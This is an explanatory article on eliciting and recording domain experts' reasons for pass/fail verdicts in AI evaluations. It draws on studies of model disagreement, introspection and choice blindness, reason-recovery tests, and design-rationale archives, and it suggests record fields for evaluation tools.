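Some of his other examples show what a critique can leave unclear. In one, an assistant cancels a customer's flight without asking for confirmation. The expert calls this a critical oversight but passes the output because the assistant did what the customer asked. In another, an assistant asks for an account number without first verifying the customer's identity, and the expert fails the output for this critical oversight. A new employee could understand both critiques and still not know how to judge the next oversight, because the expert didn't record what would have reversed the first verdict. Perhaps the expert would have failed the cancellation if the ticket had been non-refundable.

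Husain recommends pass/fail verdicts over a rating scale because nobody knows what separates a 3 from a 4. hamel.dev's *Why do you recommend binary (pass/fail) evaluations instead of 1-5 ratings* (2025) adds that annotators often choose the middle of a scale to avoid a hard decision, and that detecting differences on a scale takes larger samples. The expert then uses the critique to record details the verdict leaves out, such as that an answer was mostly right. This advice comes from practice. At Honeycomb, the judge agreed with the expert on more than 90% of queries after three rounds of revision, but Husain does not compare it with a judge given only verdicts or one built from scores.

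Relying on one expert is more open to dispute. Husain argues that a single authority keeps the verdicts consistent, because colleagues hold different opinions about what is acceptable. Chrome for Developers warns that an automated judge built on one person's verdicts will inherit that person's biases, and recommends three or more experts. One expert isn't always consistent either. Honeycomb's expert, Phillip Carter, realised when he read the automated judge's critiques that he had been judging some unusual cases inconsistently. A company that can afford only one expert can at least follow the Chrome team's suggestion to have her rejudge a random 10% of the cases a week later, without seeing her first verdicts.

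The two guides also differ on when to write a rubric. Chrome for Developers recommends that experts agree on one before labeling anything, so that they apply the same standard. hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a collection of advice by Husain and the researcher Shreya Shankar, recommends that experts write free notes first, because reviewers with a checklist tend to overlook problems that aren't on it. Experts also change their minds about what is good as they see more outputs, which the guide calls *criteria drift*. Free notes are the better start when the task is new, but experts lose little by first writing down a standard that is already settled, such as a company's definition of revenue.

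When an output takes many steps, *AI Evals* suggests that beginners note only the first failure, since an early mistake often causes later ones. This saves time but undercounts faults that tend to come late. For example, an assistant that often picks the wrong table will seem to make few currency errors, because the expert stops reading before she reaches them.

### Finding cases on which models disagree

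Experts have time to explain only a small share of a system's outputs, so someone has to choose which ones. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, used disagreement between language models to guide the choice. They worked with transcripts of online maths tutoring, in which each *utterance* (one turn by a tutor) had to be given one of 30 labels, such as "giving a hint", "restating" or "none". Two education experts had spent six months labelling utterances, settling their disagreements and improving a codebook. The researchers started from the earliest version of that codebook and tried to improve it with a few hours of the experts' time.

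First, six models from different companies used the early codebook to label 6,595 new utterances. If careful readers of the same codebook choose different labels, its definitions may be unclear. The researchers measured the disagreement on an utterance u by its *normalised vote entropy*:

D(u) = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c / log₂ n

Here p_c is the share of the n models that chose label c, and the sum covers every label that at least one model chose. D(u) is 0 if all the models choose the same label and 1 if they all choose different ones.

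Suppose a tutor asks, "What could you do to both sides?" Three models label this "giving a hint", two "prompting an action" and one "strategizing". The shares are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, so the numerator is 0.50 + 0.53 + 0.43 = 1.46. Dividing by log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 gives 0.56. An even split between two labels would give 0.39, and a five-to-one split 0.25.

The researchers also scored each label by averaging D(u) over the votes for it. If "prompting an action" got the two votes above and six more on an utterance where every model agreed, its score would be (2 × 0.56 + 6 × 0) / 8 = 0.14. In the real data, "revoicing" had the highest score, 0.64, and telling a student that an answer is correct had the lowest, 0.19.

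He and colleagues prioritized variety when choosing cases for experts to explain, because the utterances with the highest entropy could all be examples of the same confusion. For each label, they collected the utterances for which at least one model had chosen it. They then repeatedly picked the utterance that added the most rival labels not yet covered, using entropy only to break ties. They did this for 12 labels from the high, middle and low parts of the disagreement ranking, selecting ten utterances for each.

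### Three uses of an expert's time

The researchers compared three ways for the experts to help:

- The experts edited a draft. A language model rewrote the codebook after seeing where the six models had disagreed, and the experts accepted, rejected or changed each revision to 12 of the labels.
- The experts answered questions. A model looked for patterns in the disagreements and wrote six questions about each of 12 labels. They covered what the tutor is essentially doing, what must be present, what looks similar but doesn't count, where a neighbouring label begins, how to treat an utterance that does several things, and what to do with odd cases. The experts did not see the transcripts.
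- The experts labelled and explained the contested utterances. Each expert took 60 of them, with the surrounding conversation, and wrote a reason for every label. The reasons averaged about 28 words.

A language model turned the answers, or the labels and reasons, into a new codebook. The six models then used each codebook to label 4,032 held-out utterances, and the researchers compared the results with labels the two experts had agreed on. Accuracy here is averaged over eight methods of combining the six models' choices.

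| Codebook | Accuracy | Labels open to revision | Minutes per expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial version | 53.4% | 0 | 0 |
| Model's rewrite, no expert help | 53.1% | 30 | 0 |
| Experts edited the rewrite | 53.7% at best | 30 | 53 |
| Experts answered questions | 60.5% at best | 25 | 179 |
| Experts labelled and explained cases | 64.9% | 24 | 169 |
| Experts' own final version | 57.8% | 30 | Six months' work |

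Explained labels did best, most clearly on the ten labels the models had disagreed about most. On those ten, the F1 score, weighted by how common each label is, was 0.295 with the initial codebook, 0.429 with the experts' final codebook, and 0.568 with explained labels.

Editing hardly helped. When the researchers kept the initial wording for the labels that the experts had not edited, accuracy fell to 52.0%, below the accuracy with the initial codebook. He and colleagues suggest that a model can only guess how to resolve a borderline case until an expert has ruled on it. In an earlier test that supports this, they took 336 utterances on which the two experts had at first disagreed, gave each expert's label to a separate copy of GPT-4o, and had the copies debate. Although models could find the difficult cases, the copies reached the experts' eventual decision only about half the time.

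### What the comparison can't separate

The study doesn't show how much the reasons contributed, because the experts supplied 120 labels along with their 120 reasons and the researchers didn't test a codebook made from the labels alone. They told the model to take rules only from the reasons, but they also gave it the utterances sorted by the experts' labels, which it could quote as examples. Some or even most of the gain might have come from those examples.

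How much of the codebook could change also differed. When the experts' answers could affect only the 12 labels they were asked about, accuracy reached 58.0% at best. It rose to 60.5% when the model also used what the answers implied about other labels, which opened 25 labels to revision. The explained cases led to revisions of 24 labels, so wider revision can't account for their lead over the best version of the questions, though it may account for part of their lead over the narrower versions.

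The experts had already finished the final codebook when the study began, and each estimated that they had spent about 300 hours on the whole project. Their reasons drew on what they had learned, so the result doesn't show that three hours of explaining can replace six months of work. They also did the explaining last, after the editing and the questions, and one expert reported that their own understanding grew and their responses changed over time. Experts new to the material might write much weaker reasons.

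The final codebook may also have been at a disadvantage. The experts wrote it for people, while a model wrote the revised versions for other models. The experts also kept their agreed labels unchanged as the codebook developed, so some of the test labels may not fit its final rules. These results come from one project with two experts. Even with the best codebook, the models chose the wrong label about a third of the time.

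### Which cases to select

Disagreement between models is an easy way to find difficult cases. On 825 utterances that the experts had labelled early in the project, the models' accuracy generally fell as their disagreement rose. The models should come from different companies, because in a study by He and colleagues, giving one model different expert personas changed its labels less than switching to another company's model did.

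Agreement between models is weaker evidence that a case is easy. Six models that have never seen a company's definition of revenue may all pass a query that counts cancelled orders. The entropy is 0, so the expert never sees the query. A large enough random sample will probably include some of these cases. If 5% of outputs have a certain fault, a random sample of 30 will miss it about 21% of the time, and a sample of 100 less than 1% of the time. *AI Evals* recommends that experts review at least 100 varied cases and continue until new ones stop revealing new kinds of failure.

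Anyone calculating a pass rate should keep the contested cases separate from the random ones. The contested cases are harder than usual by design, so a system will tend to look worse on them than it is.

When six judges give pass or fail verdicts, D(u) can't exceed 0.39, so evaluators should rank the cases by D(u) and not look for scores near 1. The entropy is also zero, indicating full agreement, when all six judges fail an output, even if each has a different reason. If the judges also record a category of fault, evaluators can find those cases by calculating the entropy of the categories.

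### Whether to show experts what the models said

He and colleagues hid the models' labels from the experts who explained cases, along with which label had led to each case's selection. *AI Evals* similarly advises reviewers to annotate at least 30 cases by hand before they look at a model's suggestions, which could bias them. An expert who sees "pass, correct joins and date filter" may check the joins and dates and never ask about cancelled orders. He and colleagues did not test a version in which the experts could see the labels, so the case for hiding them rests on this kind of argument.

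Showing the expert a model's critique afterwards can be useful, as it was for Carter at Honeycomb. The expert can record her own verdict and reason, read the model's, and then revise hers if she wants to. Evaluators should keep both versions. If she often changes her verdict, the critiques are either pointing out things she missed or misleading her, and a second expert can review those cases to find out which.

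### Writing reasons or approving drafts

Chrome for Developers recommends that a language model draft both the labels and the reasons and that experts correct them, because checking is faster than writing. The tutoring study's poor result for editing may not apply here, because its experts were editing general definitions, while an expert checking a draft reason can compare it with a particular output. Checking a draft also takes less time, as editing did in that study, and nobody in either source measured what the experts would have achieved by editing for three hours.

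When a model drafts reasons for an expert to approve, a draft can be true without being the expert's own reason. For example, the model may write that a query fails because it reads the raw tables, and the expert may approve this without mentioning that she would have failed the query for its handling of cancelled orders alone. She should therefore write her own reasons for the first cases of a new task and for cases on which the models disagree. For routine cases she can approve drafts, provided that she first gives her verdict and says what change would have reversed it. A draft that leaves out that change needs correcting, even if the rest is accurate.

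## Whether the stated reason is the one that decided the verdict

An expert who writes her own reason, without seeing a model's draft, can still be wrong about what decided her verdict. For example, a clumsy opening might make her distrust a legal memo, and she might then find a missing citation and give that as her reason, unaware that the opening had decided her verdict. Having to explain may also change the verdict itself. Psychologists have tested both possibilities, but mostly on students and shoppers rather than professionals judging work in their own field.

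### Confident reasons that were wrong

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a supposed consumer survey in which 52 passers-by looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked why, nobody mentioned position, and when asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

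People also credit things that had no detectable effect. In another of the experiments, 152 students read a scene from a novel in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Including the description made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the scene, but 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had read a version without the description were shown it afterwards, and they predicted nearly the same effect.

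Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people asked for a reason often apply a theory about what usually influences people, rather than consult a memory of their own thinking. An outsider with the same theory gives the same answer. If that is true of an expert, her stated reason may be no more than what a colleague would have guessed.

They also cite a 1931 experiment in which the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. When people were stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging, and within 45 seconds they typically tied a weight to a cord and swung it. Fewer than a third later reported that his hint had helped. One participant, a psychology professor, said he had pictured monkeys swinging from trees. Maier gave some people a useless hint before the real one, and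 all of them credited the useless hint.

In the *choice-blindness* experiments, people explained choices they had not made. *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) reports an experiment in which 120 people saw pairs of photographs of women and chose the more attractive face. For three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed only about a quarter of the swaps. Some gave reasons that fitted only the face they had rejected, such as a liking for earrings when the woman they had chosen wore none.

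Evaluators run the same risk when they show an expert last year's labels and ask for the reasons behind them. The expert may fluently explain a verdict she never gave, or one that someone entered wrongly. Evaluators should collect the reason in the same sitting as the verdict.

None of this shows how often people are wrong about their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson say they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Their own predictions of what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Critics soon objected that Nisbett and Wilson had not defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report, and that several of the experiments used unsuitable statistical tests. According to the encyclopedia article *Introspection illusion*, Wilson accepted in 2002 that the 1977 claims had gone too far. He did not abandon the main idea, and in their review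 *Self-Knowledge*, Wilson and Dunn still hold that people can't learn about many of the processes behind their attitudes by introspection.

### When explaining changes the judgment

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 students rate strawberry jams and compared their ratings with those of experts. Students who first analyzed why they felt as they did agreed with the experts less than students who did not. In a second study, 243 students chose college courses. Some first analyzed their reasons, and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither.

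Wilson and Schooler suggest a different cause for each group. Analyzing reasons can draw people's attention to poor criteria, on which they then base their choice. A lawyer who has to explain her verdict might likewise give the missing citation too much weight because it is easy to put into words. Evaluating many attributes can make people's judgments more moderate, so that they see less difference between the options. Asking for a score on each of a dozen criteria may have the same effect.

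But the people who did worse in these studies were students, whose judgments were compared with those of experts. Students have little practice explaining why a jam is good, whereas a database reviewer may explain failed queries every week. The studies therefore show only that an evaluator shouldn't assume explaining leaves an expert's verdicts unchanged, not that it makes them worse. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) also concede that a change of attitude doesn't prove that thinking about reasons does harm, because the new attitude could be better informed.

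### What an expert can still report

Nisbett and Wilson's own theory predicts that people will give accurate reasons when the real influence was easy to notice and is a plausible cause of the response. Decisions that follow a written rule often meet both conditions. If the finance department's definition of revenue excludes cancelled orders and the expert checks each query against it, a missing filter is easy to notice and an obvious reason to fail the query.

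According to this reply, the expert's reliability comes from the rule and not from any special insight into her own mind. The reply therefore doesn't support a reason such as "this reads as if a trainee wrote it", which cites no rule. She may also have disliked the query at first sight and then looked for a rule it broke. If she thinks aloud as she reads, the evaluator gets a record from before she had a verdict to defend, although talking may change how she works.

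A second reply is that a reason can predict an expert's verdicts without being a true account of how she reached them. Suppose she dislikes long answers but sincerely describes them as "unfocused". If nearly all the long answers from this system are unfocused, a colleague who looks for lack of focus will predict most of her verdicts. The colleague will predict wrongly when the system gives a long but focused answer.

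Anyone who relies on this reply no longer claims that the reason explains the expert's thinking, but must show that it predicts her verdicts on a held-out set. That set should include long, focused answers and short, rambling ones, because length and rambling may always occur together in ordinary outputs, making it impossible to tell which one explains her verdicts.

For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether the stated reason decided the verdict. If an expert says she failed a query because it wrongly counts cancelled orders, and it does, the developers need to fix it even if her real reason was its untidy formatting. The real reason matters more when someone wants to know which faults she would overlook or how she would judge a new kind of output.

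### Can a reader recover the verdict from the reason?

The easiest test is to show a second person the reason without the output or the verdict, and ask them what the verdict was. If they can't tell, the reason is too vague to use or doesn't support the verdict.

Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) ran this test on a large scale in *PRIMEAPE*. They collected 2,205 pairs of chatbot answers in seven languages. For each pair, one annotator chose answer A, answer B or a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and justified each choice in two or three sentences. A second person reviewed the work. The annotators had experience with such tasks but were not judging as specialists, because under the guidelines they had to reject any instruction that needed specialized knowledge.

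The researchers used a natural language inference model to score three statements against each reason: A is better, B is better, and the two are equally good. They took the statement with the highest score as the verdict the reason implied.

| Language | Verdicts recovered | Recovered when the annotator chose B |
|---|---|---|
| French | 88.0% | 75.9% |
| English | 86.9% | 71.3% |
| Urdu | 85.0% | 85.9% |
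| Spanish | 83.7% | 66.1% |
| Hindi | 82.1% | 68.3% |
| Norwegian | 80.6% | 71.8% |
| Yoruba | 56.0% | 27.1% |

The first column slightly overstates how informative the reasons are. Annotators called 95% of pairs a tie on safety and 72% on truthfulness, so someone who always guessed the most common verdict would be right about 66% of the time. With Yoruba excluded and the three possible verdicts weighted equally, the model recovered 82.7%, compared with 33% for guessing.

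The low figure for Yoruba is probably due more to the inference model than to the annotators. In thirteen of the Yoruba reasons, annotators wrote that answer B was the best in every respect, but the model classified all thirteen as favouring A. An evaluator who ran this test with software alone might have blamed the annotators.

Human readers did much better. The researchers read 75 of the annotators' reasons in English, Norwegian and Urdu, which they speak, without seeing the instructions or the answers. They correctly identified the verdict from 99% of the reasons.

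That result is less impressive because many reasons simply state the verdict. One begins, "Response A is the best overall." The researchers deleted every sentence that contained a word such as "better", "preferred" or "equally" and ran the inference model again. It recovered 71.1% of the annotators' verdicts from the remaining text, with the three verdicts again weighted equally. But the filter removed informative phrases such as "better sentence structure" and kept "Response B is more natural", so it doesn't cleanly separate sentences that state a verdict from sentences that support it.

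### Good reasons for wrong verdicts

Mikhailov and colleagues also gave their readers 390 reasons written by automated judges, about half of which defended a verdict that differed from the human annotator's. From that half, readers recovered the judge's verdict 87% of the time and the annotator's 2% of the time. In most of the other cases they couldn't tell. When the judge had agreed with the annotator, readers recovered the verdict 85% of the time, so the test did not separate right verdicts from wrong ones. A verdict counted as wrong if it differed from one annotator's choice, and some of those choices may themselves be mistaken.

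The test can't detect an invented reason either. If a shopper says that she chose the stockings on the right for their finer knit, any reader will know which pair she chose, even though their knit was no finer. A reason can therefore pass the test by supporting the verdict, even if it didn't produce it.

Conversely, whatever produced a decision may make no sense to a reader. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome*, trained a classifier to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. They then used two techniques, MaRC and ISR, to extract the passages its predictions depended on. A legal expert also picked out passages from the facts of each case, already knowing that the Court had found a violation. The expert's passages therefore justify a known outcome and don't record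 how anyone decided it.

A second legal expert read only the extracted passages for ten cases, in 30 documents, one per case from each of the three sources. For each document, this expert decided whether the passages supported a finding of violation and whether they were sufficient for one. ISR's passages failed on both counts in nine of the ten cases, and MaRC's in seven. Many were fragments, such as "stated that, based". One person made all these judgments, on only ten cases, although the title suggests that several experts took part. In an earlier exercise on five other cases, the experts each judged whether individual passages supported the outcome. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (similar to kappa, but usable with more than two judges), was 0.73 for MaRC's passages and 0.53 for ISR's.

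One automatic measure tests how confident the classifier stays in its prediction when it sees only the chosen passages. A score of 1 means it stays just as confident, and 0 means the passages are no better than a blank page. MaRC's passages scored 0.61, and randomly chosen ones scored 0.25. Other automatic measures ranked the techniques differently, so it isn't certain that MaRC's passages were what led to the classifier's prediction. Even if they were, they could still mean nothing to a lawyer, since influencing a prediction is separate from making sense to a person. The same distinction applies to a shopper who gives a sensible reason that is false.

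An evaluator could run the recovery test on an expert's reasons by taking 30 of them, half from passes and half from fails, and deleting any words that give away the verdict. A colleague would then mark each reason "pass", "fail" or "can't tell". The second legal expert knew the verdict in advance, but the colleague shouldn't, because agreeing that a reason supports a known outcome is much easier than working out the outcome.

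### Does repairing the fault change the verdict?

A stated reason makes a prediction: without this fault, the verdict would have been different. The experiment with the novel tested such a prediction by removing the description of the crib, and the readers' explanation failed. An evaluator can do the same with an output. Suppose the expert says that counting cancelled orders and mixing currencies each justify a fail. Her reasons then predict these verdicts:

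| Version of the revenue query | Predicted verdict |
|---|---|
| Original | Fail |
| Leaves out cancelled orders | Fail |
| Converts currencies | Fail |
| Makes both repairs | Pass |
| Makes neither repair, but has tidier formatting | Fail |

If she passes the version that only leaves out cancelled orders, the currencies alone were not enough for her to fail it after all. The last version, which only tidies the formatting, is a control. If she passes that one, formatting influenced her more than she reported. Without this control, an evaluator could take a pass as evidence that her stated reason was right, when she would have passed anything that looked revised.

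The main difficulty is that an expert may remember the query. If she recognizes it after it has been revised, she may pass it because it now has the changes she asked for. Namazov and colleagues could delete passages and rerun their classifier, which retained nothing from the first run. A better test for an expert is to put the fault into a sound query she hasn't seen, mix it with others, and check whether she fails it. If she does, and some weeks later passes the same query without the fault, the fault is enough to change her verdict. She may still have had another reason for failing the original query.

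The test works best when someone can repair a fault without changing anything else. An evaluator can add one filter to a query, but a memo criticized because it "doesn't understand the client" may need a complete rewrite, and any of the changes could then explain the new verdict. Small samples also make the results imprecise. If 17 of 20 repairs reverse the verdict as predicted, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 97%.

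### Does the expert give the same reason weeks later?

Chrome for Developers suggests that an expert rejudge a tenth of her cases. This can test her reasons as well as her verdicts. She should rejudge each case without seeing her first verdict or reason. Someone else, who doesn't know whether the verdict changed, then decides whether the old and new reasons describe the same fault.

Some reasons will match by chance, just as some verdicts do. The evaluator can estimate how often this happens by pairing each old reason with the new reason for a different output. Only agreement above that rate should count.

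An expert who grades the same query twice may give different reasons without having been wrong the first time. If the query has two faults that each justify a fail, she may name one in March and the other in April. The evaluator can ask her whether the fault she left out would have been enough by itself. If her verdict changes too, the evaluator can compare the two reasons to help determine whether she made a mistake or now applies a different standard.

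Consistency is weaker evidence than it seems. Someone who sincerely believes that she judges memos on their legal analysis will probably say so every time, even if layout decides many of her verdicts. The students who had not read the description of the crib predicted almost exactly what the others reported, so a shared theory can produce matching explanations from different people, and it could easily do the same for one person a month apart. This test is therefore good at catching reasons that the expert makes up on the spot, but it is likely to miss a settled mistake about how she judges.

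### Do verdicts with and without reasons differ?

To find out whether explaining changes an expert's verdicts, an evaluator can ask her for reasons on a random half of the outputs. She needs to know before she reads each output whether she will have to explain her verdict, because expecting to explain may affect how she reads. Recording her verdict first, then asking for a reason and seeing whether she changes her mind, would miss any such effect.

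Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel describe a classroom version of the jam experiment with two precautions worth copying. The control group writes out reasons for their choice of college major, so both groups write before they rate the jams. A second experimenter, who doesn't know which group each person was in, collects the ratings. In an evaluation, when the expert doesn't have to explain her verdict on an output, she could write a short neutral note about it, such as which tables a query uses. Whoever compares the results shouldn't know which half of the outputs had reasons.

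If the pass rate is 50% without reasons and 60% with them, an evaluator needs nearly 400 outputs in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 100 outputs, a team can detect only a very large effect. Having the same expert judge the same outputs both ways would reduce the number needed, but this works only if she forgets them in between.

A difference also doesn't show which verdicts are better. Wilson and Schooler could use experts' ratings as a standard, but here the standard is usually the expert's own verdict. Some outputs can be checked independently. For example, if the finance department has already published revenue for the quarter, the evaluator can check whether the expert was right about the total more often when she had to explain her verdict.

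Mikhailov and colleagues tested twelve automated judges with and without asking them for reasons, using F1 averaged over the three verdicts. Asking for reasons raised this average by 1.4 points when a judge assessed all five criteria at once, and lowered it by 1.5 points when it assessed one criterion at a time. These results don't carry over to people, but they suggest that the effect of explaining can depend on how the evaluator sets up the task.

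Evaluators can also look for influences that experts are unlikely to mention. Leaving ties aside, the PRIMEAPE annotators preferred answer A in 58% to 64% of cases on every criterion except safety. In the researchers' test of length bias, people favoured the longer answer about 60% of the time. Neither figure proves a bias, since the better answers may have come first more often, and longer answers may have been more useful. Evaluators can settle whether order matters by randomising it. If experts still choose the first answer well over half the time, position is affecting their verdicts, whatever reasons they give.

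## What to store with each reason so that it can be used again

To test whether repairing a fault reverses an expert's verdict, an evaluator needs the exact output the expert judged and the change she said would reverse her verdict. Both are easy to save when she judges the output but may be impossible to recover a year later. By then the assistant will have a new version, the finance department may have changed its definition of revenue, and the expert will have judged hundreds of other queries.

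### A complete record

Suppose the database assistant answered the request for revenue by segment with this query:

```sql
SELECT cust.segment, SUM(ord.amount) AS total_revenue
FROM raw.customers AS cust
JOIN raw.orders AS ord ON ord.customer_id = cust.customer_id
WHERE ord.created_at >= '2024-10-01' AND ord.created_at <= '2024-12-31'
GROUP BY cust.segment;
```

Here is a full record of the expert's verdict, with invented dates, versions and codes:

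| Field | Entry | Later use |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Q-0412 | Letting rules and corrections refer to this case |
| Request | "Show me revenue by customer segment for Q4 2024." | Giving a new version the same task |
| Output | The query above, in full | Checking the reasons against what the expert judged |
| Also shown | Table descriptions, but no query result and no model's critique | Knowing what else could have influenced her |
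| System | Assistant 3.2, prompt 17, database structure of 2 May 2026 | Finding out when a fault appeared or went away |
| Verdict | Fail | Calculating pass rates and agreement |
| Reason A | "It counts cancelled orders, which finance doesn't book as revenue." (her own words) | Judging other queries |
| Passage A | Line 4, which has no filter on order status | Finding the fault quickly |
| Criterion and severity A | Follows finance's definition of revenue; major | Counting faults and deciding which to fix first |
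| Reason B | "It adds euros to dollars without converting them." (her own words) | As for reason A |
| Passage B | Line 1, `SUM(ord.amount)` | As for reason A |
| Criterion and severity B | Reports one currency; major | As for reason A |
| Would reverse the verdict | "Leaving out cancelled orders and converting everything to dollars. One without the other isn't enough." | Testing the reasons on repaired queries |
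| Didn't affect the verdict | "It reads the raw tables. I'd accept that if the total were right." | Not failing other queries for this alone |
| Exception to A | Requests for the number of orders that customers placed | Not applying the reason too widely |
| Not checked | Didn't run the query; doesn't know whether the date column stores times | Not mistaking silence for approval |
| Expert | E07, analyst who approves revenue reports | Weighing her reasons and asking her more |
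| Confidence | 95% in the verdict, 80% that currencies alone justify a fail | Sending doubtful cases to a second expert |
| Guideline | Revenue reporting guide, version 4 | Finding the reasons that a new version affects |
| Date and time spent | 14 May 2026, 6 minutes | Spotting hurried verdicts and planning later work |
| Status | Current | Leaving out retired reasons |
| Access | Evaluators only | Keeping answers away from the assistant |

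The record needs the exact text of the output because the assistant may write a different query if someone repeats the request. If the expert also looked at the query's result, the evaluator should save that too, since the data will change.

Each reason has its own entry because one can stop applying while the other still holds. If finance decides to report each currency on a separate row, only reason B stops applying.

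The expert's role helps a later reader decide how much to trust a reason. A database engineer's opinion that a query will run slowly deserves more weight than her opinion of what counts as revenue. Evaluators should also check her stated confidence before relying on it. If she is 90% sure of each of 50 verdicts and a panel of colleagues upholds only 30, evaluators should get second opinions even on cases where she feels sure.

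Storing the guideline version with each reason helps evaluators tell a mistake from a change of standard. If an expert marks a query as a fail in March and a pass in June, the evaluator can see whether the guidelines changed in between.

An expert should not have to fill in 22 fields. Software can save the request, output, versions, date and time, and the evaluator can propose a criterion and severity for the expert to confirm. The expert then needs to supply only the verdict, the reasons and the answers to a few questions.

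A team can also drop fields that nobody uses. *The value of design rationale information* (2013), a study of records of software design decisions, found that keeping only the items people needed at least half the time would cut the record to about half its size. But some rarely used fields are worth keeping. For example, nobody looks up the guideline version until the guidelines change, and then it is hard to tell which reasons still hold if the version wasn't recorded.

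### What existing tools keep

MLflow, an open-source tool for tracking AI applications, has many of these fields. It attaches each judgment to a *trace*, the log of one run of an application with its inputs and outputs. The judgment has a value, a rationale, a source, a creation time and free-form metadata. It can also point to a *span*, one step of the run, but a span is too coarse to mark line 4 of a query. If a script uploads expert verdicts without naming a source, MLflow lists their source as computer code.

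The rationale is optional, and the documentation's sample code does little to encourage a good one. In MLflow's *Judge Alignment*, a guide to making automated judges agree with people, the code uploads three expert labels without reasons. Databricks' *Align LLM judges with human feedback* has a version with reasons, but one, "Missing key product features", doesn't name the features. In Databricks' *Label during development*, the rationale for a score of 4 is "Human evaluator rating". These examples are placeholders, but developers often copy sample code.

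Evaluation software can lose the explanation stored with a score when it combines or converts scores. In Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for running evaluations, the score given to an output can include an answer, an explanation and metadata. Inspect's *Changelog* (2024) lists a change to make sure that combined scores keep all three. Meridian Labs (2026) lists a similar change to Inspect Scout, a tool for analysing transcripts, so that a result with no value keeps its explanation when it becomes a score. Anyone who stores reasons in such a tool should export a few and check that they are complete.

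LangSmith, another tool for tracking AI applications, has separate fields for a comment and a correction. A correction comes close to recording what would have reversed the verdict, but it may change more than necessary. If an expert rewrites the revenue query to use the certified view, a later reader can't tell that she would have accepted the raw tables.

None of the three tools has a dedicated field for severity, confidence, guideline version, time spent, what the expert didn't check, or the smallest change that would have reversed her verdict, but all three accept extra metadata. For example, the sample code in Databricks' *Logging assessments* uses metadata to record the intended audience and the date of a fact check. A team that stores the missing fields this way should agree on their names, so that one script doesn't write "guide_version" and another "rules", and should make the important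 fields required.

Research datasets can be useful with far fewer fields. Hong and colleagues could sort other annotators' explanations into kinds of reasoning because each explanation came with its item, its label and a way to tell the annotators apart. In PRIMEAPE, each reason also belongs to one criterion, so a later user can pick out only the reasons about truthfulness, for example. Before reusing one of these datasets, an evaluator should look for the annotators' guidelines and the versions of the models that produced the outputs. Without the guidelines, she can't tell whether an odd verdict was a mistake or followed a rule she doesn't know.

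### Why engineers' archives went unread

Engineers and software designers have tried something similar. From the mid-1980s, researchers built many systems for recording *design rationale*, the reasons behind design decisions, hoping that later designers would consult them. Buckingham Shum, Selvin and colleagues (2005), several of whom took part in this work, review it in *Hypermedia Support for Argumentation-Based Rationale*. They report that a 1994 survey by Buckingham Shum and Hammond found surprisingly weak evidence that people could use these systems or benefited from them, given the effort spent building them. Burge (2008) notes in *Design rationale: Researching under uncertainty* that many of the projects, if not most, received little or no empirical evaluation.

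One problem was the notation. In many systems, designers had to divide their thinking into questions, options and criteria, and link these in a diagram. Buckingham Shum and colleagues say a beginner has to separate, classify, name and connect ideas while also designing something.

In *Assessing the usability and efficiency of Design Rationale*, Sutcliffe and Ryan (1997) taught such a notation to about twelve software designers in 20 minutes, then gave them 15 minutes to plan a safety device for a gas jet. The designers spent 31% of their discussion on the notation itself, more than on any other topic. For instance, they argued over whether "handling power failure" was an option or a criterion. Some confusion was inevitable with so little training. Eight months later, none of the seven designers who gave further feedback had used the notation again. Five said they had had no opportunity to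 use it, and no manager had encouraged them to continue.

Even people who consulted the records often didn't find what they needed. Karsenty (1996), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Design Rationale Documents*, studied designers who had the records of an earlier mechanical design. Others quote a figure of 41% from this study but disagree about what it measures. According to Sutcliffe and Ryan, the records answered 41% of all the designers' questions, and the unanswered ones included questions about how the device worked. Horner and Atwood (2006), in *Design Rationale*, say that the records answered 41% of the questions about the reasons for the design. If so, the records usually didn't serve their main purpose, which was to explain those reasons, whereas on Sutcliffe and Ryan's reading many of the unanswered questions may have been ones that such records were never meant to cover.

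A third problem was that the people who wrote the records didn't benefit from them. Grudin (1988), in *Why CSCW Applications Fail*, described this problem in software for group work (computer-supported cooperative work, or CSCW). His example is an automatic meeting scheduler. It saves time for the manager who calls the meeting, but it works only if all her subordinates keep their electronic calendars up to date, which they have no other reason to do. Grudin recommends giving everyone who does the work a direct benefit, or else reducing the work or rewarding people for it. The problem is harder to solve for records of reasons than for calendars, because the reader may not appear for years and the writer can't know what the reader will ask.

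Horner and Atwood add that designers sometimes leave reasons out deliberately because others could use them against the writer. A record with such gaps can do harm if a later reader draws the wrong conclusion from it.

### What changes when a language model can search

Retrieval was a serious obstacle for the older archives. *A Framework for Design Rationale Retrieval* (Kim, Bracewell and Wallace, 2005) points out that people can reuse knowledge only if they can find it. Free text was easy to write but hard to search, and structured notation was the reverse. A language model can match differently worded reasons that describe the same fault, so the expert can write ordinary sentences and someone else can sort them later. Horner and Atwood describe a similar approach, *incremental formalization*, in which designers record their reasons informally and add structure afterwards.

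Experts may be able to dictate their reasons instead of typing them. Grudin noted that voice messages help the speaker, who can talk faster than she types, but burden the listener, who can't skim a recording. Software can now transcribe what the expert says, which removes most of that burden, although someone should check technical terms and numbers.

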